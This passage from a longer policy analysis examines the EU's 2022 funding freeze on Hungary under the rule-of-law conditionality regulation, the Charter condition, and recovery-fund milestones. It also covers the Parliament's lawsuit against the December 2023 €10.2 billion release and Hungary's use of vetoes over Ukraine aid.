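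The Commission accepted that this package could in principle solve the problems if Hungary carried it out properly. On 13 October, at Hungary's request, the Council found that exceptional circumstances justified delaying its vote by two months. Luxembourg had asked how systemic and repeated problems could amount to exceptional circumstances. In written answers to the member states, the Commission left that question to the Council.

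Thirteen of the 17 measures had steps due by 19 November. The Commission gave its verdict on 30 November, in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council on the remedial measures* (2022). It was satisfied with eight of the thirteen, and with a ninth, on publishing public spending, apart from gaps in the data. The remaining four had serious weaknesses:

- **Integrity Authority:** It might lose its powers over a project once the government withdrew the project from EU funding. Its members lacked enough protection against dismissal, and it could not check the asset declarations of the prime minister and other ministers.
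- **Court review of prosecutors:** A judge could now overturn a decision to drop a corruption case, but the prosecutor might not have to act on the ruling. If someone else then tried to bring the case to trial, the court could reject it before hearing any evidence.
- **Asset declarations:** The law was unclear about what officials had to declare, including property abroad, and did not provide for a free, searchable public database.
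- **Public interest trusts:** Parliament extended the procurement and conflict-of-interest rules to the trusts, as promised. But from 1 November it again allowed senior politicians to hold other paid posts, including seats on the trusts' boards.

Hungary had completed most of the measures due, by number, but the Commission kept its proposal unchanged. In a letter to the Council on 9 December, the budget commissioner, Johannes Hahn, explained that the Commission had to judge the measures, apart from the one on trusts, as a whole and by their quality (Hahn 2022). This was reasonable, because a database that exposes suspicious contracts achieves little if prosecutors can ignore them. Hungary had passed more amendments on 7 December, but in Hahn's view they made only limited changes and the overall risk to the budget "remains unchanged".

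### How 70% became 55%

In its letter of 20 July, the Commission estimated that 70% of the money in three cohesion programmes was at risk. The programmes covered environment and energy, transport, and the development of towns and regions. The Commission chose these programmes because it expected 85% to 90% of their funds to go through public tenders, where it had found the main problems.

The Commission set the 70% figure by judgement and published no formula for it. Some tenders would presumably be clean, which was a reason for a lower figure, but the same problems also threatened smaller amounts in programmes that the measure would not cover. When Belgium asked which part of the suspension corresponded to which reform, the Commission replied that it could not quantify the risk precisely. In September it lowered the figure to 65% because Hungary had offered its 17 measures, although Hungary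 had yet to adopt most of the laws they required.

The percentage applied to the three programmes' entire budget for 2021 to 2027. The Commission estimated that 65% of this budget would be about €7.5 billion, which implies a total of about €11.5 billion (7.5 ÷ 0.65). The Council set the rate at 55%, or about €6.3 billion.

| Date in 2022 | Share of the three programmes | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
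| 20 July: Commission's letter to Hungary | 70% | €8.1 billion |
| 18 September: Commission's proposal | 65% | €7.5 billion |
| 15 December: Council's decision | 55% | €6.3 billion |

These amounts were estimates because the Commission had not yet approved the programmes when it made its proposal. Hahn described the €7.5 billion as about a third of Hungary's cohesion funds (Tidey 2022, Euronews). The Council's figure was closer to 29%. Each percentage point was worth about €115 million, so the Council's ten-point reduction lowered the frozen amount by about €1.15 billion.

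In the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022), ministers said they had lowered the rate because of the "number and significance" of the measures Hungary had carried out satisfactorily, and because the regulation allows them to consider how far a government has cooperated. But they agreed with the Commission that success on the smaller measures could not make up for failure on the central ones.

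The two positions can be reconciled, because whether a risk still exists depends on the package as a whole, while partial progress may make the risk smaller. The size of the reduction is harder to defend, because the Council cut the rate by twice as much for partial compliance as the Commission had for the promise of all 17 measures, and it showed no calculation. Agence Europe's *EU Council could adopt, on Thursday 15 December, decision suspending 55%* describes the result as a hard-fought compromise. National ambassadors had settled on the lower rate on 12 December, the same day that Hungary dropped its vetoes on aid for Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax, according to *Hungary closer to obtaining recovery funds, but still not guaranteed* (2022), by the Warsaw think tank OSW.

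Some critics had wanted a much larger suspension. Freund (2022), a German Green MEP, published a legal opinion in favour of suspending 100% of the money. All the money is arguably at risk if a country's controls fail everywhere. But the Commission had found problems mainly in public tenders, and even in the three programmes it expected 10% to 15% of the money to be spent without them.

The Council suspended commitments rather than payments because this was the mildest measure that would still protect the budget. Hungary could start the programmes, and it would lose nothing if it fixed the problems within two years. After that, the suspended money would lapse one annual instalment at a time. The instalment for 2022 expired at the end of 2024, so Hungary permanently lost more than €1 billion, as the European Parliament noted in 2025.

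The suspension also did not cover money the EU had already committed under earlier budgets. Luxembourg warned that this money was exposed to the same fraud. The Commission answered that it could protect those funds with its existing tools, such as financial corrections, although it had argued in its proposal that these corrections were not enough to prevent future losses.

### The ban on grants to public interest trusts

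The Council's second measure banned new legal commitments to the public interest trusts and any institution they maintain, including their universities. The ban applies to programmes that the Commission runs itself or through partner bodies, such as Horizon Europe and Erasmus+. It does not affect grants signed before the decision.

The ban took effect on 16 December 2022 and covers the entire chain of EU funding, according to a Spanish university's notice to its researchers (URJC, *Hungary's participation and Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506*, 2023). So a trust university could not avoid the ban by receiving its share of a grant through a foreign partner.

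The EU did not use a percentage for the trusts. The Commission reasoned that board members' exemption from conflict-of-interest rules could put any money a trust handled at risk, and that it could not sign part of a grant agreement. Totals for frozen funds also omit this measure because the EU had not set aside a sum for Hungary that it could withhold. The money stayed in the programmes, where other applicants could win it, so the measure hurt the excluded institutions and their students and researchers.

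The Commission would have dropped this measure if Hungary had kept to its original offer. In September the Commission had said that clear conflict-of-interest rules for the trusts would settle all its concerns about them. Hungary passed those rules in October and then undermined them within weeks by letting senior politicians back onto the boards.

### The Charter condition on cohesion funds

The European Commission also applied the separate rules for cohesion funds. According to the Commission, these contain 16 enabling conditions for particular fields and four that apply to every programme. One of the four requires a government to have effective ways of ensuring that it runs its programmes in line with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

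On 22 December 2022, the Commission approved Hungary's cohesion programmes but found that the country did not meet this condition. The Commission's broadest concern was the independence of the courts, which affected all the programmes. People whose rights are violated in an EU-funded project need a court that can hear their complaint fairly.

Three other concerns had a narrower effect: academic freedom at the trust universities, the child protection law that restricts minors' access to material about homosexuality and gender transition, and the treatment of asylum seekers. The Commission held that these affected parts of three cohesion programmes and of a separate fund for asylum and migration, according to Daily News Hungary's *EC approves Hungary partnership agreement on cohesion funding*.

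Once the programmes were approved, Hungary could open tenders and start projects, but it mostly had to pay for them itself. Telex's *EC approves 22 billion euros for Hungary, but with strict conditions* (2022) reports that the Commission could reimburse only technical assistance (the cost of running the programmes) and spending that helped Hungary meet the conditions. Advance payments continued, and Tibor Navracsics, the minister responsible for EU funds, expected 130 billion forints from them, roughly €320 million at the time.

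The cohesion rules do not require an estimate of the risk. A concern about the courts could therefore block far more money than the Council's decision on corruption, without a vote among the governments.

### The 27 super milestones

On 30 November, the same day it found the remedial measures insufficient, the Commission endorsed Hungary's plan for €5.8 billion in recovery grants. The EU had to commit 70% of each country's grants by the end of 2022, which helps explain the timing. Without an approved plan by then, Hungary would have permanently lost about €4.1 billion. The EU kept the money available but attached strict conditions to it.

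The European Commission's *Commission finds that Hungary has not progressed enough in its reforms* (2022) sets out the conditions. The 27 super milestones include all 17 remedial measures, four court reforms and two requirements for monitoring and auditing the recovery money. These items add up to 23, but the plan splits some remedial measures into several milestones.

The four court reforms required Hungary to:

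- give more power to the National Judicial Council, a body of judges that acts as a check on the administration of the courts
- reduce the risk of political influence over the Supreme Court
- stop public authorities from asking the Constitutional Court to review final judgments
- end the Supreme Court's power to review the questions that other judges send to the European Court of Justice.

Hungary had to complete all 27 reforms to receive any money, so the government had little financial reason to complete some if it was unwilling to complete them all. If it reversed a completed reform, the Commission would stop further payments. This was a safeguard against the backsliding that the European Court of Auditors later warned about.

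### How the three routes overlapped

The Council rejected Hungary's argument that the Commission should rely on the ordinary rules for each fund instead of the conditionality regulation. The Charter condition stops only reimbursements, while the regulation also allows the EU to suspend commitments and advance payments. The super milestones protect only the recovery money. The EU used all three. The Council decided on the regulation's measures and the super milestones, and the Commission alone decided on the Charter condition. The three overlapped in the reforms they required and in some of the money they blocked.

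| | Conditionality regulation | Charter condition | Recovery facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money affected | €6.3 billion of cohesion funds | About €22 billion of cohesion funds, including the €6.3 billion | €5.8 billion in grants |
| 17 remedial measures | Required | Not required | Required |
| Four court reforms | Not required | Required | Required |
| Monitoring and audit of recovery money | Not required | Not required | Required |
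| Academic freedom, child protection law, asylum | Not required | Required for parts of some programmes | Not required |
| Who imposed it | Council, by qualified majority | Commission | Council, when it approved the plan |
| Who can release the money | Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Commission | Commission, after consulting national officials |

These routes therefore affected at most about €27.8 billion at the end of 2022, made up of €22 billion of cohesion funds and €5.8 billion of grants. Adding the €6.3 billion would count it twice, as would adding the €7.5 billion, which was the earlier proposal for the same suspension. The Paris think tank Institut Delors (2025) also lists up to €9.7 billion in recovery loans, but this was a ceiling on what Hungary could borrow, and the plan approved in 2022 contained only grants. The amount actually frozen was less than €27.8 billion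 because advances and a few other cohesion payments continued.

Some of the money was blocked by more than one condition, so meeting one of them would not have released it all. If Hungary had completed the 17 remedial measures without reforming its courts, the Council would have had to lift the €6.3 billion suspension, but the Charter condition would still have stopped the Commission from reimbursing most spending in the affected programmes. The recovery money would also have stayed blocked, because the court reforms were among the super milestones.

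Court reform alone would have removed the main obstacle to reimbursement for all the cohesion money outside the €6.3 billion suspension. That money came to at most €15.7 billion, minus the parts tied to academic freedom, the child protection law and asylum. The four changes to the court system were therefore worth more to a government short of cash than all 17 anti-corruption measures.

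## Was the release of €10.2 billion in December 2023 lawful?

The EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on this question by late November 2026. On 13 December 2023 the Commission found that Hungary had met the Charter condition with respect to its courts. This allowed the government to claim up to about €10.2 billion from the cohesion funds and other funds under the same rules. The European Parliament sued the Commission over that decision in March 2024. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, one of the advocates general who advise the Court's judges, concluded that the release was unlawful. But she thought the Parliament had not proved its most serious charge, that the Commission released the money to stop Orbán from blocking EU decisions on Ukraine.

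### The judicial reform of 2023

When the Commission approved ten Hungarian programmes in December 2022, it wrote the court reforms it wanted into the approval decisions. Hungary's parliament passed Act X of 2023 the following May to carry out the reforms.

The largest change concerned the National Office for the Judiciary, which runs the courts. The Hungarian parliament elects the office's president, who could, for example, cancel a competition for a judge's post when the judges had ranked an unwelcome candidate first. The National Judicial Council, which the judges elect, had few means of stopping this. The act requires the council's agreement for such decisions and gives the council its own budget and the right to go to court.

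At the Supreme Court, known as the Kúria, the problem was political influence over the president and the choice of judges for each case. In 2020 the Hungarian parliament had elected András Zsolt Varga as president against the advice of the National Judicial Council, although he had never been a judge in an ordinary court. The Commission wanted future presidents to have judicial experience and to serve only one term. It also wanted the Kúria to assign cases by fixed rules that the parties could check, and to stop members of the Constitutional Court from becoming Kúria judges without a normal application.

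The act also dealt with the Commission's other two demands, which concerned public authorities' appeals to the Constitutional Court and preliminary references (questions that judges send to the Court of Justice). The Kúria had declared one such reference unlawful in 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled two years later that the Kúria had no right to do this.

These changes were substantial, and the act covered all four areas. The dispute is about gaps in the new rules and their timing. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *CJEU Case C-225/24 / Opinion* (2026), a set of extracts from Ćapeta's opinion, quotes the test that the Commission set itself in 2022. Hungary would meet the condition once it had put the amendments in place "and those amendments are being applied". But in December 2023, parts of the new system were still in a nine-month transition period.

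### Three days in December

On 13 December, the Commission released the €10.2 billion, a little under half of Hungary's cohesion money. In a separate decision that day, it kept the €6.3 billion frozen under the conditionality regulation because Hungary had not solved the problems with corruption and public contracts. The two decisions are legally consistent because they rested on separate conditions. Regular payments from the recovery facility also stayed blocked.

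EU leaders met in Brussels the next day to decide whether to open accession talks with Ukraine. Any one of them could block the talks, and Orbán had said for weeks that he would. Instead he left the room at the suggestion of the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks. This worked because the European Council can make such a decision as long as no leader in the room objects. Orbán said afterwards that he had wanted no part in a bad decision and that Hungary could still stop Ukraine's accession at many later points.

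Orbán still vetoed a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine that same night, and accepted it only in February 2024. On the morning of 15 December he told Hungarian state radio that he would use the EU budget negotiations to demand all the money that remained frozen.

### Was the release a trade?

The Parliament believes that the Commission gave its favourable assessment in exchange for Orbán's walk out of the room. It never saw the letters that the Commission and Hungary exchanged between 11 and 13 December, so it relied on circumstantial evidence, which the extracts published by FRA list:

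- Orbán had repeatedly linked funding for Ukraine to Hungary's frozen money.
- Posts on social media showed him outside the room during the decision on accession talks.
- A member of the Commission had made remarks that the Parliament considered revealing.
- The Commission drafted the decision only in English.
- It made a payment to Hungary on 27 December, when its offices were closed for the holidays.

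The Parliament added that the Commission was not obliged to finish its assessment by 13 December and never explained why it did not wait until Hungary was applying the reforms.

The posts prove only that Orbán left, which nobody disputes. The language of the draft is stronger evidence, because EU institutions must write to a member state in its own language, so an English-only decision suggests haste. The payment on 27 December also looks hurried, though the EU's budget year ends on 31 December and a finance department may have its own reasons to pay before then. Orbán's statements are good evidence that he wanted a trade, but they cannot show that the Commission agreed to one.

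When MEPs accused the Commission of offering money to get Hungary to drop its veto, it replied that the two decisions were unconnected, according to Європейська правда's *Мадяр закликав Європарламент відкликати позов щодо заморожених коштів для Будапешта* (2026), a report by a Ukrainian news site. Some of the facts support the denial. Hungary had passed its reform seven months before the summit, and the Commission kept the €6.3 billion frozen on the same day it released the €10.2 billion. Hungary also vetoed the €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, which fits poorly with a bargain, at least one that covered Ukraine as a whole. Європейська правда describes the release as an attempt to win Orbán's consent to that aid. If that is right, the attempt failed at the summit.

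A third possibility, between these two accounts, is that the Commission thought the reform nearly good enough and hurried its decision because the summit was close. This would explain the date, the English draft and the missing reasons without any explicit agreement. It probably best fits what is publicly known, but the letters of 11 to 13 December could change that.

Commenting on the Parliament's lawsuit, Daniel Freund (2025), the Green MEP who had wanted all of Hungary's money suspended in 2022, spoke of "dirty deals" and accused the Commission of letting Orbán blackmail it. Commentators on the other side also suspect political motives, but they use that suspicion to criticise conditionality itself. The European Conservative's *Luxembourg Court Weighs Battle Over Hungarian Funds* presents the case as proof that EU conditionality is two-faced, because the case raises the question of whether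 political rather than legal criteria decided when Hungary got its money.

### The Parliament's lawsuit

The Parliament brought case C-225/24, *Parliament v Commission*, on 25 March 2024, and Hungary joined in support of the Commission. The Parliament sought annulment on three legal grounds, or pleas, arguing that the Commission had misapplied the conditions and made obvious errors in assessing the reforms, that it had failed to give reasons for its decision, and that it had misused its powers.

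The judges heard the case in October 2025. At the hearing, the Commission stressed that nobody had challenged its 2022 approval decisions. The Parliament could therefore argue only that Hungary had not done what the Commission demanded, not that the Commission should have demanded more.

The Commission argued that Act X was in force well before December 2023 and had given the National Judicial Council its new powers over the National Office for the Judiciary. It said the nine-month transition concerned only management and organisation and did not stop the council from using those powers. It called the rules on electing the council's members marginal. The Parliament had also complained about the points system, which ranks applicants for judges' posts. The Commission replied that it had set no deadline for changing that system, so the delay could not count against Hungary.

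### Ćapeta's rule: reforms in force and applied

In her opinion of 12 February 2026, Ćapeta starts by distinguishing between setting conditions and checking them. In her view, the Commission has wide discretion when it decides what a government must do, limited by the aim of protecting the EU's money and the duty to ensure respect for the Charter. It has in principle no discretion when it later checks whether the government has done it. The cohesion rules treat an enabling condition as met only when all its criteria are met, and Ćapeta counts the specific demands on Hungary among those criteria.

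From this she concludes that the Commission may not pay until the reforms are both in force and effectively applied, according to the Court's press summary, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026). A law is in force once it is legally binding, and applied once officials and courts follow it in practice. For example, a judicial council may have a legal right to block an appointment while its members still lack the staff, documents or working rules to use it. If the Commission paid at that stage, a government could leave the law unused once it had the money.

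Ćapeta would give the Commission "some leeway" in applying this rule, because it cannot foresee everything. It could release money to a government that has not fully met a requirement, if EU money is no longer at risk. It could also refuse to pay a government that has completed every item but has meanwhile undermined the reforms by other means. In either case it must explain the departure so that the Court can check it. If the Commission had asked for ten changes and received nine, it could still pay after showing why the tenth no longer mattered, but it could not simply record that the condition was met.

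This approach answers the European Court of Auditors' worry about box-ticking, but requiring rules to be "applied" is a problem when they rarely come into use. The new requirements for the Kúria's president, for instance, would not be used until the post fell vacant, and Varga had begun a nine-year term in January 2021. The Commission could not reasonably have withheld billions until then. Under Ćapeta's approach, it could have paid earlier if it explained why it did not need to wait, so in practice much depends on the quality of the Commission's reasons.

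### Errors in applying the conditions

According to the CJEU summary, Ćapeta found that the December 2023 decision broke this rule by allowing payment before the required reforms had entered into force or were being applied. She also found that the Commission had not explained this and had not properly assessed three parts of the reform: the independence of the Kúria, the appointment of Constitutional Court members as judges, and the removal of obstacles to preliminary references.

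Ćapeta rejected one of the Parliament's complaints, that the Kúria's president could stay in office indefinitely if the Hungarian parliament never reached the majority needed to elect his successor. She called this too hypothetical to justify annulment. She added that the Commission could not have demanded the president's removal anyway, since EU law protects judges from dismissal. The Commission also had not asked Hungary to take the election of the president away from parliament.

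Her other criticism concerned the law on the protection of national sovereignty, which the Hungarian parliament passed on 12 December 2023, one day before the release. The law created an office to investigate people and organisations suspected of serving foreign interests, and critics saw it as a means of targeting journalists and civil society. If a government weakens one set of safeguards while it repairs another, the Commission should consider both.

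The Commission confirmed at the hearing that it had known about the law. It said it had no evidence at the time that the law could weaken the mechanisms that protect Charter rights in Hungary, and it argued that the Parliament had shown no link between the law and the independence of judges. The Parliament had also pointed to problems in the EU's regular reviews of Hungary, but the Commission said the Parliament had not explained why they were systemic and serious enough to matter. The Commission also said that the complaint that Hungary had hardly consulted anyone about the judicial reform was no legal ground for finding the condition unmet.

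The argument about judicial independence has some force, because the release concerned only the courts. But Ćapeta objected that the decision neither showed that the Commission had considered the sovereignty law nor explained why that law did not offset the reforms. This omission looks worse given that the Commission opened proceedings against Hungary over the same law in February 2024, less than two months after the release, partly because it believed the law violated the Charter.

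### Failure to give reasons

EU institutions must state the reasons for their legal acts. The Commission had a possible excuse for explaining little, since its decision was addressed only to Hungary, which knew the background and had no wish to complain. The Commission also never published the decision.

Ćapeta argued that the Commission owed its reasons to EU citizens as well as to the Hungarian government, because its decision released public money it had withheld over rule-of-law concerns. The Commission had given no reasons for departing from the requirements it set in 2022.

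If the judges annulled the decision only because the Commission gave inadequate reasons, the Commission could in theory adopt it again with better ones. The errors in applying the conditions would be harder to correct, because a later explanation cannot change whether Hungary was applying a reform in December 2023. Still, the duty to give reasons may affect future cases more. Whatever its motives, the Commission will find it harder to release money quickly before a summit if it must explain each unmet requirement in writing.

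### Misuse of powers

The Parliament turned the accusation of a trade into a plea of misuse of powers. In EU law, an institution misuses its powers when it acts solely or mainly for a purpose other than the one for which it received them. The applicant must prove this with objective and consistent evidence. The Parliament therefore had to show that the Commission released the money mainly to win Orbán's cooperation, rather than because it thought the courts had improved. Evidence that the summit influenced the timing was not enough.

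Ćapeta found too little evidence for the claim and proposed that the Court reject it. eucrim's *AG*, a summary in a journal on EU criminal law and the protection of EU finances, also reports that the evidence fell short. Her conclusion that the Parliament had not proved a deal leaves open whether the Commission made one. The Parliament would have had difficulty proving it without the letters from the days before the summit.

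The Commission's motive matters little to the outcome of the case, because the judges can annul the decision on either of the other two pleas without ruling on motive. It matters more to the reputation of conditionality. A finding that the Commission checked the reforms badly would call for more careful checks, while proof of a trade would have shown every government with a veto that it could exchange that veto for money.

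### No judgment by late November 2026

An advocate general's opinion does not bind the judges, although they often reach the same result. Daniel Freund's *EU Advocate General* (2026), published on the day of the opinion, calls the payout illegal in its headline, but only the Court can decide that. In June 2026, a Brussels correspondent for the Budapest radio station Klubrádió expected a judgment in the autumn (*Magyar Péter Brüsszelben*). In August, eucrim's case page, *Case C-225/24*, still showed the opinion as the latest step. By late November, there was no news of a judgment or of the Parliament dropping the case.

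The new Hungarian government wants the Parliament to withdraw its action. On 18 June 2026, before meeting Metsola, Magyar said in a video from Brussels that he would ask the Parliament to do so, or at least to seek a pause. He argued that a decision taken under the previous government should not endanger money that belonged to the Hungarian people. Metsola promised only to examine the request. HVG's *Az EP vizsgálja, meg lehet-e szüntetni a Magyarország elleni 7. cikkelyes eljárást* (2026) reports that she said the Parliament had sued because the Commission made procedural errors, and that a friendly relationship with Magyar did not mean the action would automatically be withdrawn.

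Klubrádió reported that MEPs were divided. Some thought the steps Magyar had taken and the commitments he had made were sufficient, while others wanted every promised law passed and every measure carried out first.

The Parliament can end the case by withdrawing, and Hungary would then be safe from this claim. But the judges would never rule on whether the Commission may pay before a government applies its reforms. The Parliament sued to establish a limit on the Commission, and that limit is just as useful after the change of government in Budapest. If the Court confirms the limit, it will also apply when the Commission wants to reward a government it likes, including Magyar's. Withdrawing at his request would give Fidesz a fair argument that the Parliament cared about the legality of the payments only while Orbán was receiving them.

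### What annulment would mean for money already paid

When the Court annuls a decision, EU law normally treats it as if it had never existed. Annulling the release would therefore mean that the Charter condition had remained unmet after 13 December 2023, and the reimbursements the Commission made under the release would lose their legal basis. HVG reports that Hungary could face a new freeze and also have to repay what it had received since 2023. Klubrádió, which mistakenly describes the money as pandemic funds, says that Hungary would in principle have to return the €10 billion and that the result would be chaos.

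Both descriptions probably overstate the danger. The €10.2 billion was the most Hungary could claim, and Hungary could not owe more than the Commission had reimbursed. Advance payments did not depend on the decision, and neither does the money the EU released in 2026 after new reforms.

The treaties also allow the judges to keep some or all effects of an annulled act in place, and they sometimes do this when people have relied on it in good faith. Here, towns and companies have built things with the money. But the Hungarian government knew from March 2024 that the payments were under challenge. Ćapeta's proposed ruling, as FRA reproduces it, would annul the decision and divide the legal costs without preserving any of the decision's effects.

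If the Court followed her, the Commission would have to respond, and could reassess Hungary's courts based on how they work now rather than in 2023. The nine-month transition ended long ago, so the objection that Hungary was not yet applying the reform may now be much weaker, but the Commission would need to address the gaps in the rules on the Kúria and on preliminary references separately. A positive assessment would let Hungary claim for future spending and resubmit claims for earlier spending. Hungary might have to return money and then receive much of it back, or the Commission might set one sum against the other.

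A negative assessment would harm Hungary much more. The Commission could recover the money by deducting it from later payments, and Magyar's government would have to cover the difference from the state budget. Orbán's government had the use of the money for more than two years before the election, and the threat of a judgment that might come after it had left office gave it little reason to reform the courts further.

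## What could Hungary extract with its vetoes?

Hungary could not veto the freeze, but it kept its veto in other fields. About 80% of EU laws pass by qualified majority, according to Heinz and Batista Cabanas's *The unanimity trap* (2026), while foreign policy, sanctions, enlargement, taxation and the long-term budget need the agreement of all 27 governments. A government whose funds are frozen can therefore withhold its consent in one of these fields until the others make concessions on the money. The freeze gives it a reason to use this bargaining power, which it would lose if the EU suspended its vote under Article 7.

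The political scientists Patrick Müller and Peter Slominski call this tactic "hostage-taking", in a chapter of Wiesner and Knodt's *The War Against Ukraine and the EU* (2024). It works when delay hurts the other governments much more than the one that blocks. Aid to Ukraine was an obvious target after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, because most governments thought it urgent and Orbán's did not. But governments expect one another to use vetoes rarely and to justify them by the matter at hand, so a government that openly trades its vote for unrelated concessions loses goodwill. Müller and Slominski therefore expect a blocking government to offer pretexts, such as procedural obstacles or demands that look legitimate but mainly prolong the talks.

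Because of such pretexts, it is often hard to tell whether a veto had anything to do with the frozen money.

| What Hungary blocked | What it received | Link to the frozen money |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum corporate tax and €18 billion for Ukraine, 2022 | Approval of its recovery plan, and a suspension rate of 55% instead of 65% | Documented |
| €50 billion for Ukraine, December 2023 to February 2024 | A yearly debate on the aid, but no further release of money | Orbán announced it as his aim |
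| EU refunds for arms sent to Ukraine, for two years until 2026 | No known payment | Inferred |
| Ukraine's accession talks, 2024 to 2026 | A minority-rights agreement with Ukraine, after Orbán had left office | Denied |
| €90 billion loan for Ukraine, February to April 2026 | Repair of an oil pipeline | None evident |

### The package of December 2022

In late 2022 Hungary was blocking a 15% minimum corporate tax, which some 137 countries had negotiated, and an €18 billion EU loan to help Ukraine run its hospitals, emergency shelters and electricity supply. It wanted the Council to set a lower suspension rate than the 65% the Commission had proposed, and it needed the Council to approve its recovery plan. OSW noted that Hungary was the only member state still without an approved plan.

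The ambassadors settled all four matters on 12 December. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted an EU diplomat who said "There is a deal" and listed Hungary's two vetoes and the two concessions. Agence Europe's *"Megadeal" in the Council on the protection of the EU's financial interests* described the files as politically linked. The Council then adopted all four in one written procedure, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Outcome of written procedure on aid to Ukraine, minimum tax*. The Council officially attributed the lower rate to Hungary's partial reforms, so the legal text doesn't mention a trade, but the other evidence for one is strong.

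Hungary had less leverage than the outcome suggests. On 10 December the Council had rewritten the Ukraine loan so that member states could guarantee it individually if Hungary kept blocking a guarantee from the EU budget. Governments had also considered adopting the tax without Hungary, and Poland was blocking it anyway. Winzen (2023), in *How backsliding governments keep the European Union hospitable for autocracy*, concludes that the other governments had found ways around both vetoes and could have outvoted Hungary on the suspension. They still cut the suspension rate, which Winzen considers a concession that neither Hungary's reforms nor its voting power justified.

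Winzen's explanation is that ministers dislike outvoting a colleague. Müller and Slominski report that twelve governments, led by France, Germany and Italy, had asked the Commission to reconsider its proposal, while the Benelux countries, Denmark, Sweden and Latvia supported it. The Commission refused to reconsider. The Dutch, French and German parliaments were also demanding a suspension, so the governments voted for one but made it smaller than the Commission had proposed. Anna Lührmann, a junior German minister, said afterwards that her government had hoped to hold back more, according to DW's *EU strikes deal to lift Hungary's block on Ukraine aid*. That is hard to reconcile with Germany's earlier request, unless the vote in its parliament had changed the government's position.

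Hungary thus got the suspension reduced by about €1.2 billion and kept most of its recovery grants from lapsing. The reduction is the clearer concession because the Commission had already endorsed the recovery plan.

### The €50 billion for Ukraine

Orbán tried again at the December 2023 summit, where he vetoed a four-year package of grants and loans for Ukraine that required a change to the EU's long-term budget. He then openly demanded the rest of Hungary's frozen money. But he gave way at a special summit on 1 February 2024. The leaders promised to debate the aid every year and, if needed, to ask the Commission for a review after two years. They did not give him the yearly veto he had wanted, and they released no more of the frozen funds.

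Blauberger and Sedelmeier (2024), in *Why the EU has started to act against democratic backsliding*, attribute the result to preparations by the other leaders, who had explored ways to pay Ukraine without Hungary and increased the pressure on Orbán. Schilin-König, in *Eine (un-)aufhaltsame Bedrohung*, also treats the Ukraine package as a case in which the other governments successfully countered a veto threat.

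The European Conservative's *The EU's Financial Weapon*, a commentary sympathetic to Orbán, calls it obvious that leaders agreed in December to release money in exchange for his flexibility on Ukraine's EU membership. The Commission denies this. Even if they did, the deal did not secure the aid package, because a government paid for its consent to one decision can still veto the next.

### Vetoes that brought no visible payment

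The European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU budget, refunds member states about 40% of the cost of weapons they give Ukraine from their own stocks. Hungary blocked the refunds for two years. This frustrated large donors such as Germany and the Netherlands, according to Ukrinform's *Hungary lifts block on Ukraine arms reimbursements*, citing Politico. The dispute over EU funds may have been one reason for the block, but there is no evidence that anyone offered Hungary money to end it.

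Hungary also refused to let Ukraine and Moldova open the first "cluster" of accession talks, a group of chapters on the rule of law and human rights. By March 2025 its government was stressing the danger to Hungary's economy and security and planning to send citizens questionnaires on the subject, according to OSW's *Hungary hardens its stance on Ukraine* (2025). Hungary also objected to the treatment of about 100,000 ethnic Hungarians in western Ukraine. This grievance was real and had support across Hungarian politics, so it is hard to establish that Hungary's refusal was linked to the frozen money.

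Hungary could also bargain with its veto in NATO, which it would have kept even if the EU had suspended its voting rights. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, and every member had to ratify their entry. Hungarian officials partly blamed their delay in ratifying on parliament being busy with the reforms Brussels demanded. In March 2023 the deputy prime minister, Zsolt Semjén, asked for another week because of talks with the Commission. Müller and Slominski read this as a signal to the EU. But once Turkey dropped its objection to Finland, Hungary risked being the only member holding up Finland's entry, and its parliament approved it on 27 March.

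### The €90 billion loan

In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. Orbán accepted the plan after securing an exemption from its costs, which Slovakia and the Czech Republic also received. The other 24 members will pay about €3 billion a year in interest (Liboreiro, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*). The exemption benefited Hungary but had nothing to do with the rule of law.

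The loan still needed one amendment to the EU's long-term budget, which required unanimous approval. Orbán blocked the amendment in February 2026, along with a 20th package of sanctions on Russia. He demanded that oil flow again through the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian crude across Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. A Russian attack had damaged the pipeline in January. According to Tidey, European Council president António Costa wrote to Orbán that Hungary risked breaching the duty of sincere cooperation, which obliges member states to work together in good faith.

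Lucas Schramm argues in *A Deal Is a Deal* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that this veto went beyond hard bargaining. Package deals are normal in the European Council, but Orbán reopened a settled agreement that already shielded Hungary from the cost. Schramm attributes this to the Hungarian election of 12 April, in which Orbán campaigned as the defender of Hungarian households against foreign pressure. Breaking the promise is more objectionable than linking a loan to oil, since governments routinely combine unrelated issues.

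The veto ended later in April, after Orbán lost the election but before Magyar took office. Cyprus, which then chaired most Council meetings, had already put the loan back on the agenda when Ukraine announced that it had repaired the pipeline. The EU gave the loan final approval two days later. Hungary got the repair it had demanded, but the election result probably did more to end the veto. The frozen money cannot explain the timing, because the funding agreement came more than a month later.

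### How the other governments worked around Hungary

Most of the methods bypassed Hungary's consent instead of trying to win it. The choice of legal basis mattered most. EU sanctions normally need unanimous renewal every six months, which gave Hungary regular chances to bargain. In February 2023, Hungary blocked a proposal to lengthen the interval to a year. But in December 2025, the EU extended the freeze on Russian state assets under Article 122, a treaty provision for serious economic difficulties that requires only a qualified majority. The EU set up the €90 billion loan through enhanced cooperation, which lets a group of member states go ahead within the EU's framework, according to The Public's *EU seeks to circumvent national vetoes*.

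Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London, describes a similar shift in defence (2025). The EU has increasingly treated arms purchases as an internal market matter, which governments can decide by qualified majority. This saves time, but it stretches powers that member states had agreed to use only within limits. Governments can also sign agreements outside the EU, though Ovádek notes that these receive less scrutiny.

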